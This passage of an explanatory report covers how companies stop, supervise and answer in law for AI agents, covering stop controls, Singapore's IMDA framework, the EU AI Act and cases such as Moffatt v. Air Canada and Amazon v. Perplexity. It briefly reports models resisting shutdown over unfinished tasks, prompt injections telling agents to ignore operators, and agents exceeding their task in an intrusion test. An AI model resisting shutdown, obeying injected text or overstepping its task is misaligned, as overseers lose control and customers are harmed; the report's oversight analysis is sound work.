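Knight also broke the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls designed to stop orders from reaching the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, seem to have the wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and decided that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought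 under the rule.

### Where trading differs

As in automated trading, a limit on an agent has to be able to stop an action by itself. A person watching a screen can't keep up with 1,500 trades a second, and would struggle even with a few refunds a second.

Trading is easier to limit than an agent's work in other respects. Every order has a price and a quantity, so a broker can add them up and set a maximum. An agent might issue a refund, reschedule a parcel and send an insulting email, and no single number covers all three. Orders also leave through a few known connections, while an agent that can run code may find many ways out. An agent that meets a limit may also try something else, whereas SMARS repeated one mechanical error.

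Most companies can reasonably stop a customer-service agent on weaker evidence than a broker would need to stop a trading program. Without the agent, customers wait longer for an answer. Switching off a trading program can leave the broker with billions of dollars in shares it never wanted, and prices keep moving while it sells them.

### Agents that must accept being stopped

Developers also want the model itself to cooperate. Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models in September 2026. It is meant to guide development from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not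 yet used the draft in training, so it is not yet evidence of how any model behaves.

A cooperative model is useful because it can finish the step it is on, leave the customer's booking in order and report what remains. But a company can't rely on cooperation, because the company is most likely to need the stop control when the agent's judgement has failed. A prompt injection may contain instructions to ignore the operator, and an overeager agent may treat the stop as another obstacle to finishing its task. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) cites research by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), who found that unfinished tasks led some leading models of the time to resist shutdown.

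Even an agent that would follow a stop instruction may receive it too late. If staff type "stop" into the conversation, the model won't process the message until the harness next prompts it, and a tool call already running may take several minutes to finish.

The control therefore has to act on the systems around the model. The harness should end the loop, the gateway should refuse further calls, and the payment system should reject the agent's key. Cancelling the key in the shop's own records is not enough if the payment system keeps accepting it until it expires. The shop also has to stop any subagents and empty the queues, or emails the agent wrote before the shutdown will still go out half an hour later. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop* (2026), a blog post about human resources software, adds that the company must preserve the evidence and repair any damage already done.

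The shop can combine the two approaches by asking the agent to finish its current step and cutting off its access after 30 seconds, whether or not it has finished. Staff can test this by pressing the button on a quiet morning and counting the actions that still take effect.

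## What do regulators require while an agent is running?

Whether the law requires the shop to have such a button depends on where it does business and what its agent is for. Very little of the binding law in force in December 2026 was written with AI agents in mind. Singapore has published detailed advice on running agents, but companies don't have to follow it. The European Union has binding rules on logs, human oversight and incident reports, but they cover only certain uses and mostly start in December 2027. In the United States, companies mainly have to work out how older laws apply.

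### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore launched IMDA's framework for agents in January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after hearing from more than 60 companies. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents the framework as guidance. Companies are not legally required to follow it, but Singapore's ordinary laws still apply to whatever their agents do.

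The framework covers four areas, which for the shop would mean roughly this:

- *Assess and bound the risks upfront.* The shop decides which jobs suit an agent at all, and limits its tools and permissions.
- *Make humans meaningfully accountable.* It settles who is responsible for the agent and which actions need a person's approval.
- *Implement technical controls and processes.* It tests the agent before launch, releases it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
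- *Enable end-user responsibility.* It tells customers that they are dealing with an agent, what the agent can do and whom to contact if something goes wrong. It also trains staff, so that they don't forget how to do the agent's work.

IMDA wants limits to be enforced by software where possible, not by instructions to the model. A model may ignore or lose track of an instruction, and different users tend to write different ones, while a rule in the system is the same for everyone. In its case study on OpenClaw, IMDA applies this to approvals. The system should hold an action until a person approves it, because an agent that is only told to ask may not do so. Cartagena and Teixeira's results support this preference, since telling models to verify authorisation did not prevent forbidden calls.

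Several companies are usually involved in one agent. IMDA describes a supply chain of the model's developer, the platform the model runs on, the firm that builds the agent, the suppliers of its tools, the deployer (the organisation that uses the agent) and the end users. The shop is the deployer and remains accountable for the agent, so IMDA advises it to use contracts to settle what each supplier owes it on security, performance and data protection. If a supplier can't provide a log of tool calls, for example, the shop should find another supplier, build its own agent or give this agent less to do.

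The drug company MSD has taken the last course. By default, it confines agents built into other companies' software to that software, so they can't act across MSD's own systems. A small shop would find it harder to get good terms from a large AI developer, and voluntary guidance gives it no extra bargaining power.

IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends having people check the agent's work at a few chosen points and using automated monitoring and audits for the rest. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, handles its internal IT requests this way. Its agent closes about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the riskiest 10%. IMDA gives no error rate for any of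 the three groups, so the example shows that the arrangement is workable but not how safe it is.

### When EU law treats an agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is binding, and it applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there. It divides most duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. A shop that builds its own agent is both.

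The Act's rules on logs and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These are regulated products such as medical devices, safety components of such products, or systems with a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education and essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, judged by its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

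The agent's capabilities matter much less. An agent that refunds customers is not high-risk, even if it has access to the shop's bank account, because refunds are not on the list. Recruitment is on the list, so an agent that can only read and sort job applications is high-risk. IMDA, by contrast, starts from the agent's actions.

Under the European Commission's draft, adding human review does not lower a system's risk classification. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters, which IMDA presents as good practice. X0PA's system would still be high-risk under the draft, but the human checkpoints would count towards meeting the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

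A provider can claim an exemption if its system only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. It can't do so if the system profiles people. The exemption also raises the question of what counts as one system when several agents share a job. Suppose an employer uses three:

1. One agent reads applications and converts foreign degrees into standard categories.
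2. A second scores each applicant against the job description.
3. A third emails interview invitations to the ten with the highest scores.

The first agent's work would probably be exempt on its own, since the Commission lists classifying degrees as an example of a preparatory task. But the scores depend on that work, and the three agents together decide who gets an interview. The Commission would therefore assess them as a single high-risk system. It says explicitly that this applies to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Otherwise a provider could escape the rules by dividing the work into small enough pieces.

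The Commission published these guidelines on 19 May 2026, and they are still a draft. The vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, while the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

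### The new dates

The European Union's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The main reason was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were unfinished. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, partly because of this, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, says only one such standard for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management. A provider designing a log or a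 stop control for an agent still has no official standard to follow.

The Omnibus also added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, under "other emerging AI technologies". This makes little difference for a recruitment agent, because its provider can carry out the required assessment itself.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless public authorities are meant to use them. An employer that installs a screening agent in November 2027 to benefit from this exemption may not keep it for long, because developers replace the models inside agents every few months, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

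### What a high-risk agent will have to do

Suppose a company offers an agent that ranks job applicants, and a shop uses it to hire drivers. From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require the agent to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people recognise when the agent may be causing a risk and monitor how it works in use. The company and the shop must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

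The Act doesn't list which events a recruitment agent must record, so the provider will have to decide whether to record, say, the text of each application or only the score. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an agent whose errors are hard to detect, since Anthropic needed about seven months to find its January intrusion.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent for human oversight. People must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

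The Article requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk, the agent's autonomy and the setting. It does not require a person to approve every action. If 2,000 people apply to be drivers, the shop might have a manager review the whole shortlist and 100 randomly chosen rejections, and give her the power to suspend the ranking. Without a standard, it is unclear whether that would be enough. The answer should also depend on how many bad rejections she catches.

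Under Article 26, the shop, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the agent. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If the shop has reason to think the agent poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Singapore's framework leaves that decision to the company.

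### Reporting incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a ranking agent systematically marked down women, that would fall into the last group. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days depending on the incident, as the law firm Jones Walker notes. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

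The time limit starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has longer to report. The Commission published draft guidance on reporting in September 2025. The draft covers when a provider counts as aware and how to judge whether the AI system caused the harm, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act it belongs to. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The most natural reading is that Article 73 has nothing to apply to until then.

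Two other reporting duties already apply. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body (European Commission, 2025). It has applied since August 2025. Data protection law also requires any company to report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the shop's agent emails one customer's address to another, this is probably the relevant rule, and it makes no difference that an AI system sent the email.

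The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. For the systems it supervises, the office can demand access and explanations, order a company to preserve data, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to cooperate.

### A refund agent and a screening agent compared

The table shows how the rules apply to the shop's two agents.

| | Refund agent | Agent that screens job applicants |
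|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act? | No | Yes |
| People must know they are talking to AI | Since 2 August 2026 | Since 2 August 2026, if it talks to applicants |
| Automatic logs, kept for six months | Not required by the Act | From 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight and a stop control | Not required by the Act | From 2 December 2027 |
| Suspension if the agent poses a risk | Not required by the Act | From 2 December 2027 |
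| Report of serious incidents under Article 73 | No | In effect from 2 December 2027 |
| Report of personal data breaches | Already required | Already required |

The provider has to build a notice into the agent telling customers that they are dealing with AI. The law firm Paul, Weiss says a sentence buried in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough under the Commission's July 2026 guidelines.

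The difference between the two columns makes some sense. When the refund agent refunds the same kettle ten times, the shop loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to prevent a repeat. When the screening agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the mistake harms the applicant, who will probably never learn about it. The Commission justifies the classification in a similar way, arguing that recruitment controls access to a livelihood and that employers know far more than applicants do.

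But the refund agent can also hurt people who have no control over it. It handles addresses and sends emails, and a parcel or message sent to a violent ex-husband could do more harm than a lost job interview. The AI Act still requires no log or stop control for this agent, because its purpose is harmless.

A small change in an agent's job can also make it high-risk. Suppose the shop bought its refund agent from a software company and now has it decide which customers can afford to pay in instalments. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, so the shop would take on the provider's duties as well as its own, including the technical documentation for an agent it did not build.

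### The United States

Few American laws or court decisions mention AI agents explicitly, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. One exception is an executive order of June 2026, which directs the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The order doesn't require companies to log, limit or supervise their agents. It also seems aimed at people who set out to break the law, so it would be a poor fit for a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI's agents went beyond their task in a test.

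The federal cybersecurity agency CISA and its partner agencies have issued guidance similar to Singapore's, recommending least privilege, human oversight, logging and clear accountability. Like Singapore's, it is not binding, but a company that ignored it might struggle to justify that decision after an accident.

In 2025 California enacted a law, effective January 2026, that bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law matters for compensation but sets no rules for running an agent.

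Older laws on computer access may restrict what an agent can do on other companies' websites. A large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that used customers' accounts and disguised its activity as ordinary browsing. A federal district court issued a preliminary injunction against the agent. At that stage, the court did not accept that the customers' permission was enough. The injunction is on hold during an appeal. If the court's view prevails, an agent may need permission from both its user and the site it visits. The shop would then need to check whether the courier's terms allow an agent to rebook deliveries.

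Consumer protection law also applies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices whether a person or a program carries them out, so it could act against a shop whose agent falsely tells customers that their refunds have been sent.

Technical standards for AI agents are at an early stage. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, launched an agent standards initiative that includes work on security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires a company to follow them.

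Finance has stricter rules for agents that handle money, with no equivalent for the shop's refund agent. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, warned that agents might act without human approval or beyond a user's authority. It suggested that brokers track what their agents do and restrict what they can do. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rules apply whatever technology a broker uses. Any orders an agent sends to an exchange must also pass the checks in the SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital broke.

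### An agent with no fixed purpose

People disagree about whether laws like these can work for agents. On 16 November 2026, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group argued in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" for AI. They want the EU to enforce the AI Act fully, and they want stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for AI that is highly autonomous or whose effects are hard to reverse. Applied to agents, the worry is that a law based on intended purpose depends on someone knowing in advance what the system will do, and a law based on human oversight depends on someone being able to keep up with it.

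Baker McKenzie's lawyers, who take a more conventional view, consider the law unsettled but point out that agency, contract, tort and computer-access law already give regulators and claimants ways to challenge what an agent does. Courts will generally look to the people and companies behind the agent when assigning responsibility. On this view, existing law already gives companies reason to limit and monitor their agents.

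A general-purpose agent is a good test of both positions. Suppose the shop buys an office assistant that can do anything an employee can do with a computer and a web browser. The AI Act's requirements depend on how the provider sells the assistant and how the shop uses it.

Under the Commission's draft, an agent presented as broadly useful, without consistent limits, counts as intended for high-risk uses too, especially when those uses are foreseeable. A provider that advertises its agent for "any office task" would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements, even if most customers only wanted help with spreadsheets. Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service would not help if the advertisements promoted them. So the Act can classify an agent with no fixed purpose, but doing so means treating a lot of harmless work as high-risk.

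Most providers will presumably try to avoid this by excluding recruitment, credit and the other listed uses in all their materials. If the shop then deliberately uses the agent to rank drivers, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it knows little about how the agent works. The Act normally obliges the original provider to help in such cases, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The exclusion therefore leaves the shop without the documents it needs.

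The hardest case arises when nobody chooses a high-risk purpose. For example, a manager might ask an agent to deal with her inbox and answer whatever looks important. Forty of the messages are job applications, and the agent replies to five and archives the rest. It has then screened job applicants, a use the provider excluded and the manager never requested.

Baker McKenzie's position on responsibility holds up well here. The shop can't escape discrimination law by blaming the agent, and EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. But those laws mostly give the applicants a remedy afterwards, and the 35 people whose messages the agent archived may never find out what happened. A log and an overseer who knew that the agent was rejecting people would have helped them. The AI Act requires these controls only for systems that somebody has classified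 as high-risk, and nobody had a reason to classify this one that way.

The critics are therefore right that intended purpose is a poor basis for deciding when controls apply to a general-purpose agent. Their objection to human oversight is weaker, at least as a reading of the Act, because Article 14 allows oversight through monitoring, sampling and a stop control. IMDA accepts that people can't watch everything and recommends a similar approach.

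Legislators could instead tie some duties to an agent's actions. They might require a log and a stop control for any agent that can reject a person's application or pay out more than a certain amount, whatever purpose its provider sold it for. This would cover the inbox, but it would also burden many small businesses whose agents do little harm, so the choice of thresholds would matter a lot.

Providers could also enforce their exclusions in software. Under the Commission's draft, an exclusion is judged by what the provider's documents say, but a model-based check that blocked the agent from sorting job applicants would do more to prevent the excluded use. Such a check would miss some cases, particularly when the task is as vague as "deal with my inbox". The shop could take a simpler precaution and have applications sent to a mailbox that the agent can't open.

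## Who answers in law for what an agent did?

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that an AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court, and expects courts not to treat it as a legal person. When an agent's mistake costs somebody money, any dispute is therefore about which person or company pays.

Four main parties could be liable for a mistake by an agent like the shop's: the user who gave the instruction; the deployer, here the shop, which chose the agent and gave it access to the payment system; the company that built the agent, or one of its tools, and designed the checks; and the provider that trained the model that proposed the action. More than one may be liable for the same mistake, depending on the kind of claim.

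### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada did not accept claims after travel, and the reply linked to a page stating this. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within days, but the airline refused.

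The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada objected that the correct answer was one click away. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

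According to the ruling, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal described this as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, a description many accounts attribute to the airline, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

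The case concerned a statement, and as a small-claims decision it doesn't bind other courts. It clearly resembles one where the shop's agent promises a customer a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow. It is less helpful when an agent pays the wrong person, but a company would struggle to explain why it should answer for its software's statements and not its actions.

### Did the agent have authority?

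Agency law governs what happens when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. Both have to agree to the arrangement, which a program can't do. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that agency law regards computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, but courts may still borrow the tests for deciding when its actions bind the company that uses it. Frankfurt Kurnit describes three:

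- *Actual authority* comes from what the principal told or allowed the agent to do. The shop gives it expressly by setting a $500 refund limit, and may give it by implication if it watches the agent refund delivery charges for months without objecting.
- *Apparent authority* comes from what the principal led an outsider to believe. A customer who accepts a $450 settlement from the agent on the shop's website can reasonably assume that the shop stands behind it.
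- *Ratification* happens when the principal knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act. If the agent books an extra van without permission and the shop loads it anyway, the shop will have to pay the courier.

A secret limit may therefore do little to protect the shop against outsiders. If the agent isn't supposed to promise more than $200 but the customer can't know that, a larger promise may still bind the shop. A limit protects the shop reliably only if software enforces it or the customer knows about it.

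*Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software, extends agency law to the supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him, one of them less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday replied that it sells software and isn't an employer. But federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim to proceed on that basis (United States District Court, N.D. California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024)).

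The alleged agent is Workday the company, not its software, though summaries of the case often fail to distinguish the two. The claim depended on delegation, and the judge found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate* quotes her warning that treating software and human decision-makers differently would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

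The judge dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group. This matters for AI systems because applicants don't have to prove intent.

In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants who might join his age discrimination claim, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) stresses that the legal standard at that stage is low. In June 2026 the court rejected Workday's argument that it couldn't be liable under California's employment law if the employer using its software wasn't. It held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The court also allowed claims by applicants outside California, because they allege that Workday ran the screening from its California headquarters.

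None of these orders decides whether Workday's software discriminates. Fellows (2026) warns in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that employers will probably still face claims even if suppliers become liable too. If the shop's screening agent marks down older drivers, the shop can't use *Mobley* to pass the claim on to its supplier.

### Contracts that no person read

The shop's agent might book a van on the courier's website without any employee seeing the booking. Baker McKenzie explains that the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines "electronic agents" broadly enough to include AI agents. Under the Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent made it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves courts to decide when an agent's action meets that condition.

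Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed it. The Act also lets a customer cancel a mistaken order, such as 10 kettles instead of 1, if the shop's agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must tell the shop promptly once she notices the mistake, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them. A confirmation step therefore protects the shop from such cancellations as well as protecting the customer from mistakes.

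The rule covers an individual's error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it doesn't help the shop if its own agent books ten vans instead of one. That case falls under the general law of mistake. Courts are reluctant to release a party from a contract because of its own mistake unless the other side caused the error or had reason to know of it, or enforcement would be grossly unfair. A courier that normally sends the shop one van might well suspect that an order for ten was a mistake, but would have no reason to question an order for two.

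The law is also unclear when the customer uses her own AI agent. The mistake rule applies to an error made by an individual, and a court may or may not treat her agent's error as hers. Frankfurt Kurnit raises a related problem about consent, since a customer whose agent clicked through the shop's terms may never have seen them.

### What reasonable supervision would mean

A customer whose address the agent emails to a stranger could sue the shop for negligence. She would have to prove that the shop failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her harm. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to examine how a company chose its supplier, tested the agent, monitored it, kept people involved and responded to incidents. It also expects the standard to rise as practice improves, so supervision that looks adequate today may later count as negligent.

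American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a shop could spend $500 a year to maintain a rule that lets its agent email only the address on the order. Without the rule, the agent sends private details to the wrong person about once every two years, causing an average of $5,000 of harm each time. The expected harm is $2,500 a year, five times the cost of the rule, so the shop would find it hard to defend leaving the rule out.

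Reasonable care probably wouldn't require a person to approve every email. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. A claimant's lawyer could cite that figure against a company whose only safeguard was an approval button. Ignoring voluntary guidance from IMDA or CISA could also count against the shop.

A Californian law, AB 316, stops companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. The shop could not answer the customer's claim by arguing that the agent, rather than the shop, decided to send her address. Baker McKenzie points out that other defences remain, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. The shop could still argue that the stranger already had her address, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the supplier was partly to blame.

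AB 316 doesn't make the shop liable, because the customer still has to prove negligence or some other claim. It may also be hard to tell which defenses the law rules out. A company that can't argue "the agent acted autonomously" may argue instead that the agent's action was unforeseeable, and the two arguments are much the same when an agent does something surprising. The unforeseeability argument has become weaker since 2026, when several AI developers published detailed accounts of agents going beyond their tasks.

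### When the product is defective

In product liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective but usually not that anyone was careless. American courts developed these rules for physical goods, and how far they apply to software agents is unsettled. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent lacked adequate guardrails or let high-stakes actions through without approval. The court would then ask whether a safer design was feasible. A claimant would look for evidence like Railway's 48-hour delay, because a company that already delays deletions on one route would struggle to argue that it couldn't delay them on another.

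The European Union's product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states have until then to write it into national law. Claimants in a state that misses the deadline may have to wait for the national law, because a directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company.

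Suppose a European shop's agent, bought from a supplier, emails a customer's new address to her violent ex-husband, and he attacks her. She would have to prove her injury, a defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the supplier doesn't disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes the defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that the defect or link is likely.

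The supplier couldn't reduce its liability to her by blaming the attacker, or exclude it by contract. If the fault lay in the model, she could also claim against the model's provider as the maker of a component. A shop that had developed the agent for its own use would itself be the manufacturer.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property (unless it is used only for business), or the loss of data they don't use professionally. The directive would not cover PocketOS's deleted database, a rejected job applicant's lost salary or a shop's mistaken refunds.

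### Amazon v. Perplexity

When a person sends an agent to another company's website, a court may have to decide who has entered the site. That was the question in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the best-known American case about AI agents. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the browser's users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart.

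The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the district court's preliminary injunction in March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports, and overturned it on 4 August. Its reasoning depends on how the Assistant works:

1. Amazon's server sends a page to the browser on the user's computer.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
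3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser, which communicates with Amazon.

Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for the Assistant's actions because its servers directed them. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, because on these facts the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. The Assistant could not be the one gaining access either, because the CFAA applies to persons and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that the CFAA is also a criminal law, so the court resolved any ambiguity against liability. The court was concerned that Amazon's reading could expose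 ordinary users to prosecution.

The court limited the scope of its opinion: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying that it did not address whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as tort. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists other open questions, including whether Perplexity had authorisation and whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as accessing a site. The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so the case continues.

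The Ninth Circuit decided only who "accesses" a website under two computer-access laws, and did not hold any user liable. But *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum* (Vaughn, 2026) presents the ruling as making users, not AI developers, liable for what agents do. Users do face some risk, because a footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's right to regulate their access through its terms of service.

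On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity on 10 September and that the August ruling stands.

A rule based on which computer contacts the website may not last. Many agents run on their provider's servers instead of the user's computer, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that this design may lead to a different result. In the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable because it kept using Facebook's site after Facebook had withdrawn permission, even though Facebook users had given theirs. The August ruling distinguished that case but didn't overrule it.

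Wu would instead ask who the agent was acting for. An agent that does what its user asked would be presumed to share her right to access the website, whichever computer it runs on, unless the website shows that the provider was using her login for its own purposes. This is a better test of responsibility, because moving a program to another computer doesn't change who benefits from it. But it is harder to apply, since the website can't see what the user asked for. Wu answers that the website can examine the requests it receives and get the rest through the court's disclosure process, which would be slow and expensive.

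An agent that rebooks the shop's deliveries through a browser on the shop's own computer resembles the Assistant. The court did not decide how the law treats an agent that works from its supplier's servers. The courier's terms could forbid both kinds of agent.

### Who pays for $4,000 in mistaken refunds?

Suppose a customer asks how to return a $400 coffee machine. The shop's agent mistakes this for a refund request and pays her ten times, because it keeps getting false errors saying the payment failed. She hasn't returned anything, so the whole $4,000 is a mistake. The shop bought the agent from a supplier, which built it on another company's model.

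The shop should first ask the customer for the money. People generally have to repay money they receive by mistake, though a court may excuse someone who spent it in good faith before learning of the mistake. This customer could hardly claim she believed the shop meant to pay her ten times for a machine she still had. If she has moved abroad and the shop recovers nothing, the remaining dispute is between the shop and its supplier. It depends mainly on their contract, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence or product liability claims.

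If nothing else went wrong, the shop will probably bear the whole loss, because it gave the agent access to the payment system and allowed refunds of up to $500 each. AB 316 would stop a supplier in California from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but not from arguing that the shop had set the agent up badly.

The shop had set a spending limit of $1,000 a day per customer, but the supplier's software failed to apply it. A working limit would have let two refunds through and held the third, so the failure caused the last eight payments. The supplier bears those, which total $3,200, and the shop bears the other $800. If the shop had switched the limit off against the supplier's advice, it would probably bear the full $4,000.

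The limit worked and held the third refund for approval, but an employee approved it and the seven that followed. The supplier will argue that the shop itself decided to pay the last $3,200. The shop's best reply would be that the approval prompt showed only "refund, $400" and left out the refunds already paid.

*A defect in the model.* Tests show that the model tends to repeat payments after an error, which explains nine of the ten refunds, or $3,600. The shop usually has no contract with the model's provider, so it would rely on its supplier's promise that the agent would work properly. The supplier would then try to recover the money from the provider, whose terms may exclude or limit such claims. A supplier that knew of this tendency should have added a check for duplicate payments.

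The shop pays $200 a month for the agent, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at twelve months' fees, or $2,400. If the supplier's software had ignored the spending limit, the supplier would owe $2,400 instead of $3,200.

| What happened | Supplier probably pays | Shop bears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else went wrong | $0 | $4,000 |
| Supplier's software ignored the spending limit | $3,200 | $800 |
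| The same, with damages capped at $2,400 | $2,400 | $1,600 |
| Employee approved the held refunds | $0, unless the prompt was misleading | $4,000 |
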